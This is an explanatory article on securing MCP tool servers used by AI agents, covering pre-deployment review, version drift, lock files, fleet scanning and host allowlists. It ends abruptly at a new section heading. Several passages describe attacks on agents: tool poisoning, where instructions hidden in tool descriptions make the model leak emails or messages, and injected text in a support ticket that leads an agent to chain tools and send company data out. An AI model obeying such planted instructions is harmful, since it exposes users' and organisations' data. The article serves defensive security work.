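# Runtime controls for AI tool servers: fleet scanning, egress policy and secrets management

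## What an AI tool server is and what a review checks

An AI tool server is a program that lets an AI agent do things such as search a folder, query a database or send an email. The agent is a language model running inside a host application, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program, and on its own the model only produces text. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic popularised from November 2024. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the number of publicly available servers at more than 16,000 by August 2025, the vast majority from community developers. The project that maintains the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits in July 2026.

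Because these servers reach real files and accounts, some organisations check each one in a pre-deployment review before allowing it. Runtime controls are safeguards that act later, while the server is installed on a machine or running. Following a single request through the system helps show why both are needed.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent about the weather in New York, as in the example in the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The host application has already started or connected to the weather server. A component of the host called a client manages this connection, and the host runs a separate client for each server. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a catalogue that lists one tool, `get_weather`, with a one-line description in English and a schema that requires a location. The host passes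 the catalogue and the user's question to the model.

The model then chooses. No programmer has wired the word "weather" to `get_weather`. The model matches the question to the description and writes a call with "New York" as the location, which the client passes on as a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code, presumably by asking some weather service over the internet, and returns a line of text: 72°F, partly cloudy. The host gives that text to the model, which writes the answer. (Older accounts of MCP have the two sides open with a handshake. The July 2026 version dropped it, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity.)

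The catalogue of tools can change while the server is in use. The server may notify the client of a change, and the client then fetches the new list. The specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe that approval step as the primary defence against harmful agent actions, and often the only one. But the prompt covers only tool calls, and a tool server is an ordinary program. Its code can open files or contact other computers at start-up, or during a harmless-looking call, without exchanging any MCP messages with the host, so even a user who reads every prompt carefully would not see this happen.

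### Local servers, remote servers and launchers

A local server runs on the same machine as the host application. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the host reaches it over the network. Users typically add a local server by pasting a few lines into the host's configuration file. This one, adapted from Model Context Protocol's tutorial on local servers, adds two:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
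    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
               "/Users/ana/Reports"]
    },
    "brave-search": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-brave-search"],
      "env": { "BRAVE_API_KEY": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

The `npx` command fetches the named package and its dependencies, then runs the package. (`uvx` does the same for Python packages.) The `-y` flag skips the installation prompt. Neither entry names a version, so this file doesn't ensure that the machine runs the copy a reviewer read. The user pastes the configuration only once, and most hosts, as Zhao and colleagues describe them, then start every listed server at each launch without asking again.

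The folder in the first entry is a setting, and the server stays within it only if the server's own code is written to do so. The operating system applies the permissions of the user's account, and the tutorial warns that the server can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The second entry contains a credential, a key for a search service. The host passes it to the server as an environment variable, a named value that any code running inside the server can normally read, including code from libraries that the server's author never looked at.

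The entry for a remote server is little more than a web address. The server's code never reaches the user's machine, so it has no direct route to the user's files. But whatever the agent sends to the server leaves the machine, and the reviewer may have no code to read. The operator can also change the server at any time. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* contrasts this with local packages, which change only when the user installs an update, and adds that few people inspect what an update changed. If the launcher entry doesn't pin a version, though, even a local package may update without anyone deciding to install the new version.

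People use "MCP server" for both kinds, and Gaire and colleagues warn that the shared name leads them to misjudge what a server can reach. Neither kind is always safer. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency prefers local servers for private data because they reduce leakage, but a local server without a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can touch) can access anything the user's account can.

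### What a reviewer looks at

There is no standard review. App stores vet what they distribute, but anyone can publish a tool server on the big code-sharing sites, and Zhao and colleagues found that even the sites dedicated to MCP servers lacked robust auditing. Each organisation therefore draws up its own list of checks. Microsoft has described its internal process in unusual detail. However, it gives no figures on how often the process catches anything, and parts of the process are still goals.

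A review can sensibly start with who published the server, which the server's name does little to prove. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that two Slack server packages with official-sounding names were available from the Python package registry, although Slack had not released a server at the time. A listing in the MCP registry shows only that the publisher controls a code repository or a web domain, and involves no code review or malware scan. The reviewer also checks whether anyone still maintains the server, since many popular ones have been abandoned.

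The reviewer next examines the source code, for which the NSA recommends the most stringent audit an organisation has. The audit checks whether the code's behaviour fits the server's purpose. A weather server, for example, should not read the user's home folder. The reviewer needs to read the start-up code as well as the functions behind the tools, because start-up code runs as soon as the host launches the server. Malicious code there can cause harm before the model has called any tool.

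The server also depends on libraries written by other people. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with software, or with a component it relies on, before people install it. Microsoft's *MCP04* describes an invented but realistic case in which an attacker takes over the account of the only maintainer of a small, popular library and publishes a version that copies environment variables to an outside machine during installation. An attacker with this kind of access could collect the search key in the configuration above.

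To guard against this, a reviewer can ask for a software bill of materials, an inventory of every component, and compare it with lists of known vulnerabilities. OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, a checklist from a software-security non-profit, also calls for exact version numbers, hashes to verify them, and provenance attestations, which are signed records of where someone built a package and from which source commit. Fixing the version keeps a server on the copy that somebody examined, even if that copy was already bad.

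A review has to cover tool descriptions as well as code, because the model acts on the descriptions. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model inside a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs coined the term in its *MCP Security Notification* in April 2025 and reported that major AI providers and host applications were susceptible. The attack works because the model reads the full description, which host applications usually don't show to users. For example, the description of a document summariser might include a hidden instruction to collect email addresses from the documents and send them elsewhere. The tool's code could be clean, so a code audit alone would not rule out the attack. Microsoft's reviewers test for such instructions and keep a snapshot of the approved descriptions for later comparison.

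The remaining items are permissions and credentials. For permissions, the reviewer compares the folders, networks and system functions the server needs with those its installation instructions grant. Zhao and colleagues show how a published configuration can give a server access to the machine's entire disk while appearing to confine it to a container. The reviewer makes the same comparison for credentials, which give access to online accounts. The NSA cites a GitHub server whose users granted it blanket access, so a compromised tool could read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a thief who steals a broad token can reach unrelated systems, and that revoking the token interrupts every task that relied on it. Microsoft requires short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens and rejects servers with credentials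 embedded in their code.

### How a reviewed organisation still gets hurt

A careful reviewer can miss malicious code, which is easy to write and hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues ran existing scanners on malicious servers they had generated and judged the detection insufficient. Other dangers arise only when an agent combines servers. Errico and colleagues point out that code review assumes a program's behaviour follows from its source, whereas an agent decides during the task which tools to combine. Suppose one server reads customer tickets, another queries a data warehouse and a third sends email. Each could pass review, but a malicious instruction planted in a ticket could still lead the agent to use all three to send company data to an outsider.

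A server can also change after a correct review. Drift is any difference between the approved server and the one now running, and researchers have measured it in published servers. The guide behind *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), warns that a dependency update can quietly widen a server's privileges. According to the NSA, such changes often need no new approval. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use, so a reviewer who connected once and read the catalogue would have approved it.

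In other cases, nobody submitted the server for review. Connecting two business systems used to require an engineer, who would at least read the specifications. Errico and colleagues observe that with MCP, an employee can do it alone and may not realise how much access the agent has gained. There can be many of these unmanaged servers, and even the best review process does not cover them.

### Detection, containment and limiting the loss

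Three runtime controls address risks that remain after review. To see how they differ, suppose the compromised library from Microsoft's example is in an approved search server and is attempting to send the server's environment variables to an attacker.

A fleet scan repeatedly searches an organisation's machines for installed tool servers and checks those it finds. It could detect that the library is no longer the approved version, or find a server that nobody had recorded. Somebody still has to act on what the scan detects, and the key may already have been stolen by then.

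An egress policy defines which outside destinations a program may connect to. Default deny blocks every connection that isn't expressly allowed. Under it, the search server could reach only the search service, so the library's attempt to contact the attacker's machine would fail. This containment works even if nobody has recognised the library as malicious, but the library could still alter or delete files on the machine running the server.

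Secrets management covers how an organisation stores, issues and revokes credentials. It limits what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. A key that works for an hour and opens only the search service gives the attacker very little. A static credential, which stays valid until someone revokes or replaces it, can give them much more, particularly if it opens several systems.

Tool poisoning fits this scheme less well, because the poisoned server does not have to send anything itself. In the demonstration with the switched description, the hostile text led the host's client to expose WhatsApp messages from a second, trusted server. Even if the hostile server's connections are blocked, an agent can still send data out through another server that is allowed to, so containment depends on what every connected server may do.

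The NSA recommends all three kinds of control: regular scans for unauthorised servers, a filtering proxy on outgoing connections, and giving each server only the access it needs. Microsoft describes a similar combination, with an inventory it is still automating, outgoing connections limited to approved destinations, and short-lived tokens. Neither gives figures for how much protection each control adds.

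## How a server changes after it has been approved

A server can change after approval in four main ways. The publisher can issue a new release. The launcher can fetch newer libraries for a release whose own version number stays the same. The server can rewrite the tool descriptions it sends to the model. A remote server's address can start leading to a different machine. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists all four as ways a trusted server can become malicious. Most such changes are ordinary maintenance, though, so a change alone is weak evidence that something is wrong.

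### New releases

Launcher entries that name no version, like the two shown earlier, allow a server to change with every new release. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected the release histories of 515 servers for *MCPEvol-Bench*. The servers averaged 18 versions each, and by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

A small change to a server can widen what an agent can do. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's machine. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a developer would call the update compatible. But an organisation that restricted commands had written its rules for one shell,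 and the agent could now choose another.

A new release can also change what an identical call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of GitHub's server. If an agent asked for a new repository and gave only its name, version 1.3.0 would create a public one and version 1.4.0 a private one. The upgrade made the server safer in this respect, but if an administrator rolled it back, any repository the agent then created without specifying its visibility would be public.

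### New libraries under an old version number

For many servers, naming an exact version in the configuration does not prevent every change, although Chi's guide for the vendor Archestra, *Pin your MCP server versions*, calls it "the entire fix". A package usually declares the libraries it needs as ranges (such as "version 2 or later"), and those libraries declare ranges for their own dependencies. When a launcher builds a fresh environment, it may install the newest version that fits each range from the public package index.

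*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that a server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although it was configured to run one fixed release and nobody had changed its configuration. James Lagermann, a director at the network-security company Corelight, found this on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including the cryptography library, the MCP development kit and a library that handles login tokens.

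The project supplied a lock file with hashes, but the launcher, `uvx`, ignored it and installed dependencies from the declared version ranges. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Few of those starts needed a fresh build, because `uvx` keeps earlier environments and can use them again. Even so, it had stored 19 different builds, all made from one commit of one release, which works out at roughly a new build every two days. In one week, the workstation's tool servers also made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

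Ordinary library updates alone could produce all 15 sets. The danger depends on when each machine updates, because a hijacked release may be live for only minutes or hours before someone removes it. Suppose one is live for six hours, and each machine that uses the library rebuilds its environment every 48 hours at a random time. Each machine then has a one-in-eight chance of installing the hijacked release, and an organisation with 100 such machines should expect about a dozen to install it.

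Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23, the recommended installation would pull dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. Exposure varies among the 23, because a server that resolves its libraries once at installation changes far less often than one that does so at every launch. The 35 are not a random sample. Lagermann said that every administrator he had talked to was running at least one server with the problem, which suggests that it is common but doesn't show how common.

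*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case of the same mechanism. The researchers recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 servers, all fixed at exact versions, and repeated the same calls over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed. Four of these tools rely on online services, including three that use weather data, which naturally changes. The other three changed after the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers at the same version numbers, apparently because the installation picked up a different version of a validation library that had been declared without an exact version. This affected only error messages and was harmless, but it could not be detected from the servers' version numbers.

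### What the public registry shows

Tool descriptions can change without any installation. Liu and colleagues found that rewritten tool descriptions and added tools were the most common changes among servers published through the npm package registry. The official MCP registry can't show how often such changes happen across the ecosystem, because it doesn't record tool definitions. For each published version, it stores a short description of the server, the names of its packages and the addresses of any remote endpoints.

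Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, used those three fields. The census covered all 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026. For the roughly 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next, making 37,160 comparisons, and classified the differences. Kraishan counted a change as silent if the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed, as when a publisher rewrote the description or moved the endpoint to another host.

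Of the servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one field, 40.6% had changed silently, and 4.2% (370 servers) had redirected a remote endpoint to a different host.

These percentages are less alarming than they sound. They leave out servers with only one version, so the 51.1% amounts to about 21% of the whole registry. Every rewritten description counts as silent, and the 36.4% of multi-version servers that had one make up roughly nine in ten of the silent group. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) notes that the registry caps this description at 100 characters. It summarizes the server and is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads.

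Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of the entries never changed. About 12% of the entries present on a given date changed within 30 days. The busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, and servers in their first week changed at least three times as often as they did ten weeks later. An organisation that approves a settled server can therefore expect less churn in its registry entry than the census's headline figure suggests. However, a server can behave differently while its entry stays the same, and neither study could observe that.

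Kraishan also scanned the source code of many of these servers for weaknesses. Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Suppose 10 of every 100 servers without silent drift had such a finding, which is odds of 10 to 90. The odds for servers with silent drift would then be about 30 to 90, or roughly 25 servers in every 100.

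Kraishan reads both silent drift and the weaknesses as signs of immature development practices. The ratio doesn't show that drift causes weaknesses, and project size may contribute to it, because larger code bases had more findings and the comparison didn't adjust for size. The ratio doesn't show malice either. A finding is a suspicious pattern in the code, and only a little over half of those Kraishan checked by hand were real problems. The most common high-severity finding was a server open to the network without authentication, which usually points to carelessness. Silent drift is still a reason to look more closely at a server, and anyone can spot it in the registry without access to the source code.

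The 370 redirected servers deserve more attention than the rewritten descriptions, because a new host may mean a new operator. Kraishan thinks most of them are routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. A host application that looks up the server by name will connect to the new address without notice. One that has the old address in its configuration will keep calling that address, even after the operator has abandoned it.

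Anyone can buy the domains of some abandoned servers. Researchers at Ox Security, a software-security company, analysed 15,465 listed servers on 5,095 distinct hostnames. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), written by one of the researchers, reports that 2.3% of the hostnames no longer resolved, meaning that they led to no machine. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured to call that server, and could reply with any catalogue of tools. Six hostnames is about one in 850, so few organisations will have this problem. It isn't clear how much of the ecosystem the study covered. The article counts five registries, whereas Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three.

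An unchanged address is only weak evidence that a server hasn't changed since approval. The Ox researcher notes that a remote server can run entirely different code from that in its public repository, and that its operator can later route traffic to a different machine.

### What a hash or a signature proves

An organisation can detect or prevent many of these changes by recording exactly what it approved. Two of the available mechanisms use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data changes the hash.

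A hash-pinned lock file lists the exact version and hash of every library a server needs, including the libraries that those libraries need. The installer downloads each one, computes its hash and stops if the result doesn't match the list. This proves that the installed files are the ones listed, but not that they are safe. If a developer generates the lock file while a malicious release is live, every later installation from that file will include the malicious copy.

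A lock file also protects users only if the installer uses it, and Corelight's `uvx` did not. *why javascript needed docker* (2025) describes a similar problem with JavaScript's npm. npm introduced its current lock file in 2017, but `npm install` updated the file by default. In 2018 npm added `npm ci`, which installs exactly what the file lists, but developers had to know to use it.

Docker ties each local server in its MCP catalogue to a Git commit, a hash that identifies one exact revision of the source code. A branch name or the label `latest` can later point to different code. However, a commit doesn't fix which library versions go into a build, and Corelight's 19 builds all came from the same commit. The hash of a finished container image also covers the libraries packed inside it.

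A host application or gateway can protect the text that the model reads by hashing each tool's definition (its description and input schema) at approval and again whenever the server sends its catalogue. A match proves that the definition is the approved one. This check would catch the switched description in the demonstration that the NSA describes, but it can't detect changes to the code behind the definition. Chen and colleagues tested the method against impostor tools that copied a genuine tool's definition but returned altered results. Selecting by definition hash found the genuine tool 20.2% of the time, compared with 19.0% for a random choice.

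Few products make even this comparison. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that requires new approval when a tool's inputs widen, although they couldn't determine this for two of them. They found only one general check for changed definitions, in Vercel's AI SDK, and it is off until a developer enables it.

Users would find it tiresome to approve every change. Ameur and colleagues replayed 604 releases of 39 servers and counted how often different rules would have prompted the user to approve an existing tool again. A rule that reacts to any change in a tool's description or inputs would have prompted the user 2,004 times, or about eight times per update for the third-party servers. A rule that reacts only to changes in the inputs would have done so 1,197 times. Their own rule, which roughly prompts the user when the new schema permits something the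 old one ruled out, would have done so 645 times. Like the inputs-only rule, with which it should therefore be compared, it ignores rewritten descriptions. Tool poisoning works through descriptions, so an organisation that adopts the rule still needs a separate check on them.

Neither kind of hash shows where a package came from. A publisher could display clean code in a public repository and upload a package built from different code. A provenance attestation records the repository and commit that the package was built from. The build service signs it, and the installer checks the signature and the repository's name. A valid attestation lets a reviewer find and read the package's source code, but it doesn't show that the code is harmless. IT Brew's *Developer tips* mentions credential-stealing malware that carried valid provenance markers.

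A supplier may also provide attestations for only some versions of its product. *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10* (Lawrence, 2026) describes attested container images and a signed macOS program for Apollo's server. Linux and Windows users who want the same assurance have to build the program from a pinned commit and keep their own provenance records.

Lock files and attestations are of little use for checking a remote server, because the user never receives its files. An organisation can still hash the tool definitions, watch for a change of host and test how the server behaves. Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's answers to a set of test calls at approval, then repeating a secret selection of those calls later. In a trial on 16 agent tasks where they had replaced the genuine servers with impostors, the checks reduced the number of tasks contaminated by false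 results from 15 to 9. Each check took about 500 test calls, and no number of calls would expose a server that returns correct answers while copying the user's data elsewhere.

### Freezing a server and missing its patches

Corelight tried a complete freeze on five servers. The team fixed each server to a commit, installed it once from a hash-pinned lock file, turned off its update checks and set the installed copy to start directly, without a launcher. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and each one's list of installed packages still matched the list from installation day. The test was short and small, and a matching package list wouldn't reveal a file that someone had edited in place. But the test does show that a freeze can hold through everyday use on the same kind of workstation where pinning only a version number had failed.

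A frozen server also misses fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, presumably because the project's lock file had not kept up. Older packages aren't necessarily vulnerable, but these would fall further behind until somebody made a new lock file.

A lock file would keep an unmaintained server exactly as approved, including any flaws. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes four high-severity flaws that the research group Glow Labs found in Anthropic's deprecated reference servers. The worst, in a server that controls a web browser, lets an attacker run any command on the user's machine. Its maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025, so no fix will come from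 that repository. Glow counted more than 17.3 million downloads of deprecated packages since July 2025 but had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

The choice between freezing and updating depends partly on how long to wait before installing a new release. Hijacked releases tend to disappear quickly, so waiting a few days avoids many of them, but a known flaw in an old library stays exploitable until someone replaces the library. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian, interviewed by IT Brew, recommends a private mirror of the package registry that holds back new versions for 24 to 72 hours. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected one the next morning.

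These two practices conflict when the repair is a new release, because a 72-hour wait leaves the flaw open for three more days. An organisation that uses a waiting period needs an exception for urgent fixes. The security company Bishop Fox advises a fresh review before any change to a pinned version. Even an urgent fix needs at least a quick review, since an attacker could label a malicious release as a security update. Freezing servers and renewing their lock files on a schedule looks better than letting dependencies float or freezing them for good, but this judgement rests on Corelight's small test and practitioners' advice, not on a comparison of how often each approach led to a compromise.

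Organisations also have to decide which approved servers to check again. Bharti found that prioritising servers whose descriptions changed most in the past misses most later description changes. The 5% of servers with the most past description changes included only about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Newly listed servers, which had no history to rank, accounted for about half of all description changes. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes and periodically checking the whole catalogue.

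## Finding the tool servers installed across an organisation

An organisation can only recheck or restrict the tool servers it knows about. *MCP-38* points out that an unauthorised server can run undetected for long periods because MCP has no mandatory registration. A local server may leave only a few lines in a settings file in somebody's home folder, and a fleet scan has to find those lines or some other sign of the server.

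### A scan from start to finish

Many organisations use device-management software to install updates and enforce settings on staff laptops. The same software can run a collector, a small program that looks for tool servers. StepSecurity's *Installation Script* describes one, a self-contained script that runs at a set interval. The default is four hours, according to StepSecurity's *Dev Machine Guard*.

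Suppose the collector runs on Ana's laptop, where two host applications both have the search server from the earlier configuration example. The collector identifies the hosts present and opens each one's configuration file. Hosts rarely keep this file in the same place, so Runlayer, a vendor with unusually detailed documentation, has to track separate locations for dozens of them. The collector copies the command and its arguments from each entry, but it should not copy the search key.

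The collector now has two entries for one server, possibly under different names, since users choose the names themselves. Trent (2026), in *Going Deeper*, recommends identifying a remote server by its address and a local one by its command plus its package or path. Ana's two entries then merge into one record. If 40 colleagues use the same server, the record gains 40 devices and the inventory doesn't gain 40 servers. Here is what Ana's record might contain, using the fields Trent recommends plus the version:

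| Field | Ana's search server |
|---|---|
| Identity | `npx` with `@modelcontextprotocol/server-brave-search` |
| Version | Not stated in the configuration |
| Transport | Local |
| Found through | Configuration files |
| Tools offered | Unknown |
| Authentication | API key in an environment variable |
| Hosts, users and devices | Two hosts, Ana, one laptop |
| Owner | Ana's team |
| Status | Not approved |

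The organisation then compares the record with its approved list and looks for an owner. Runlayer matches the laptop's username to a person, but this sometimes fails because of shared machines, contractors' naming schemes or gaps in the staff directory. Runlayer's guidance is for the security team to bring a low-risk server under management, ask the user to submit a medium-risk one for review, and act at once on a high-risk one, through device management or in person. If the team suspects malice, it should also replace the server's credentials.

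### What each source of evidence misses

Configuration files are the usual starting point, but a scan can draw on at least four other sources.

| Source | What it can reveal | Servers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Servers a user has set up, even if they have never run | Servers started by hand, and entries in files the scanner can't read |
| Running processes | Local servers in use at that moment, configured or not | Remote servers, and local ones that aren't running during the scan |
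| Package caches and metadata | Exact package versions on the disk | Remote servers, and code copied without a package manager |
| Network traffic | Remote servers that the machines contact | Local servers, which exchange MCP messages with the host inside the machine |
| Cloud connector lists | Connectors an administrator has made available | Servers that people set up on their own machines |

Each source also has its own gaps. The AI search company Perplexity has published its internal scanner, Bumblebee. According to Phantom's *bumblebee*, a copy of the project's repository, the first version reads only JSON configuration files, so it misses servers configured in the coding agent Codex, which uses another format. Runlayer reads many more formats but not yet the one used by Docker's agent, which comes with all recent versions of Docker Desktop.

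A configuration file also can't show whether a server has drifted. Bumblebee gives each record a confidence level, and a reference in a configuration file gets the lowest because it doesn't prove that an exact version is on the machine. Package metadata can supply the version, which Perplexity uses to respond to hijacked releases. *Perplexity Bumblebee Shakes Loose Hidden Threats on Dev Desktops* explains that staff review each reported compromise by hand and add the package's name and version to a catalogue, and the scanner then searches developers' machines for exact matches. One sweep shows a security team which laptops have the bad release, but only after somebody has identified it. A match may also be a cached copy left over from a server that nobody runs any more.

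A list of running processes helps to separate live servers from leftover configuration entries. Runlayer can compare the processes on a machine with the configured servers and label each server "running", "configured only" or "runtime only". The "runtime only" servers deserve a close look because the scanner found no configuration entry for them. This check is off by default. It recognises launchers such as `npx` and `uvx` while they are running, but misses a command that starts and exits between two scans.

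Finding servers through network logs takes the most preparation. Trent describes a Microsoft service that recognises MCP traffic by its protocol, so it can find private remote servers that aren't listed in any catalogue. For traffic from staff machines, the service requires Microsoft's client on each machine and TLS inspection, in which the organisation decrypts its own traffic to examine it.

### Plugins, project files and cloned repositories

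Some coding assistants accept plugins, and a plugin can add tool servers that the user may never have heard of. StepSecurity's *MCP Servers* describes an inventory that names the plugin behind each such server, so the security team knows what to remove. The scanner has to count only installed plugins. A plugin marketplace also stores template configuration files on the machine for plugins that the user hasn't installed, and a scanner that counted every configuration file would report servers that can't run.

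Project files are harder to cover. Several hosts also read a configuration file from the open project's folder. The security company SafeDep lists such files for Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code. A developer who downloads a colleague's repository may therefore get a tool server with the code. Datadog Security Labs examined this in Codex, where a project's file can name a program for the agent to start on the developer's machine. Before the first prompt, Codex runs a second trust review for command hooks, which also let a project run code, but not for tool servers defined in project files.

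A scanner can find project files only by searching folders, and it has to limit the search. By default, Runlayer searches only the user's home folder, up to seven levels deep and for at most 60 seconds. Bumblebee lets the organisation choose between a light scan of common locations, a scan of named development folders, and a deep scan of everything under a chosen folder, which it recommends for incidents. The first two could miss a project on a second drive or inside a container. Runlayer can also search containers if an administrator turns that on.

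Servers that developers clone by hand are hard to track even when the scanner finds them. Suppose Ana and a colleague each clone the same server's repository and run it from their own folders. Their configuration entries contain different paths, so an inventory that identifies local servers by path will list two servers. If Ana then edits the code, the path stays the same and the inventory shows no change. Recording the repository's address and current commit would let the inventory match the two copies, and a hash of the files would reveal the edit.

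### Why one console shows 122 and another shows 5

Trent reports that a reader looked up one organisation's MCP servers in three Microsoft administrative consoles. The Copilot connectors page showed 122 MCP connections. The AI inventory in Microsoft's security dashboard showed 5 MCP servers, as did the applications page in Defender, Microsoft's security product, which listed the same 5.

The three pages count different things. The first lists connectors that are available or turned on for the organisation's Copilot users. Microsoft enables its own connectors by default, so the number can be large even if hardly anyone uses them. The other two pages list servers that Defender has detected and classified. Both depend on what Defender can see, so the organisation may have more than five servers even though the two pages agree.

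Trent advises combining the lists. If each connection counts as one server, the two lists together contain 122 to 127 servers, depending on how much they overlap. Servers in configuration files on staff laptops may add to that. Defender can find many of these on Windows and macOS machines that have the right licence, but it shows them on another page. These figures come from a single case relayed by a blogger, and the ratio may not hold in other organisations. But any list of what people may use will differ from a list of what a detector has seen them use.

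Definitions also affect the count. Runlayer classifies a server as managed only if it runs through Runlayer's own product, and calls every other server "shadow", the usual industry term for unmanaged. A server that passed the organisation's review would still count as shadow if it connects directly. Shared files can also inflate the count. Several coding agents read the project file that Claude Code uses, so a scanner that counted entries separately for each agent would count the same server several times. In most cases, Runlayer avoids this by attributing entries in that file to a single host.

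### Servers that exist only briefly

Any inventory goes out of date, and for remote servers this can happen within days. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched for MCP servers on the public internet four times in July 2026. It collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs and package registries, and confirmed a server if it answered an MCP handshake correctly. The scan on 21 July confirmed 464 servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers.

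Padilla attributes the churn to preview deployments, restarts, developers' laptops going offline and automated tests that start a server and then remove it. Padilla also treats it as evidence that people deploy servers without a security review, but the scans didn't record whether anyone had reviewed them. The scans ended on 24 July, so they can't show how many of the 193 servers came back. Nine of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical (22%) disappeared, which suggests that the most dangerous servers may last longer than the rest, although 41 is a small number. A single researcher carried out the study, and it covers only servers reachable from the internet, so churn among local servers inside organisations could be much higher or lower.

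The 41.6% also leaves out the shortest-lived servers, since one that appeared on 22 July and vanished on 23 July would be in neither scan. Fleet scans can miss short-lived servers in the same way. Suppose a server leaves a trace for *L* hours, scans run every *T* hours, and the server starts at a random time between scans. A scan will catch the server if *L* is at least *T*; otherwise, the chance of catching it is *L*/*T*.

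StepSecurity scans every four hours by default, so a server that runs for 30 minutes and leaves nothing behind has a one-in-eight chance of being seen. With a daily scan, the chance is about 2%. If somebody runs the server for 30 minutes on ten unrelated occasions, four-hourly scans have about a 74% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.875¹⁰).

Whether a scan finds a server depends on how long the evidence lasts, which may be much longer than the server runs. A configuration entry that stays in place for a month will turn up in a daily scan even if the server runs for one minute a week. Frequent scans matter most for process lists and for servers that somebody adds and removes on the same day, though even a scan every few minutes would miss some of these. A log that the host writes whenever it uses a server is a better way to catch them. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators,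 its coding agent, Claude Code, can export the names of the servers and tools that people use. Such a log covers only one host, and an administrator has to turn it on.

### From a finding to a block

The most direct way to stop an unmanaged server is an allowlist in the host application, which then will start or connect to only the servers on the list.

Administrators can restrict servers in Claude Code in two ways. They can install a file containing a fixed set of servers, and Claude Code will then ignore almost all others, including those from plugins. Or they can set an allowlist, which lets users keep adding servers but loads only those on the list. The allowlist needs an extra setting that makes the organisation's list the only valid one. Without it, Claude Code merges that list with the user's own, so users can allow themselves more servers. Neither method covers the connectors that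 the Claude desktop app supplies to its own sessions. Administrators control those connectors elsewhere.

The protection depends on how the host recognises a server. Claude Code can match a remote server's address, a local server's exact command and arguments, or the server's name. Anthropic warns that matching by name is not a security control, because a user can give any server any name. GitHub has a strong and a weak control for its Copilot assistant. The strong one is newer. It matches addresses and commands, and blocks any configuration it can't verify. It became generally available in August 2026, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). The older one compares servers with a registry the organisation runs, but matches only names or identifiers. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says users can get past it by editing configuration files.

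An approved command that names no version permits every future release of the package. Adding a version number makes the host block Ana's unpinned entry but doesn't prevent library changes like those on Corelight's workstation. In *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings*, from the software company JFrog, the allowlist instead contains a command that starts JFrog's own wrapper program, and developers can use only the servers that the organisation has allowed in JFrog's catalogue.

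Each host application needs its own policy. GitHub's newer allowlist works in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code, but the coding agent Cline has separate settings with different names. Locking down two hosts achieves little if developers also use a third, so the scan's list of hosts is as useful as its list of servers. A host's allowlist also can't stop somebody from starting a server in a terminal.

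Some products intervene later, when the agent calls a tool. Runlayer's *The Shadow MCP Problem* contrasts scheduled scans with hooks, which intercept these calls and can block them. Hooks work even for a server that the scan hasn't found yet, but the server's start-up code may already have run by the time the agent makes a call. Blocking the server from launching prevents that, but it can confuse users because Claude Code sometimes drops a blocked server without giving a reason. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users beforehand.

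### Attested admission

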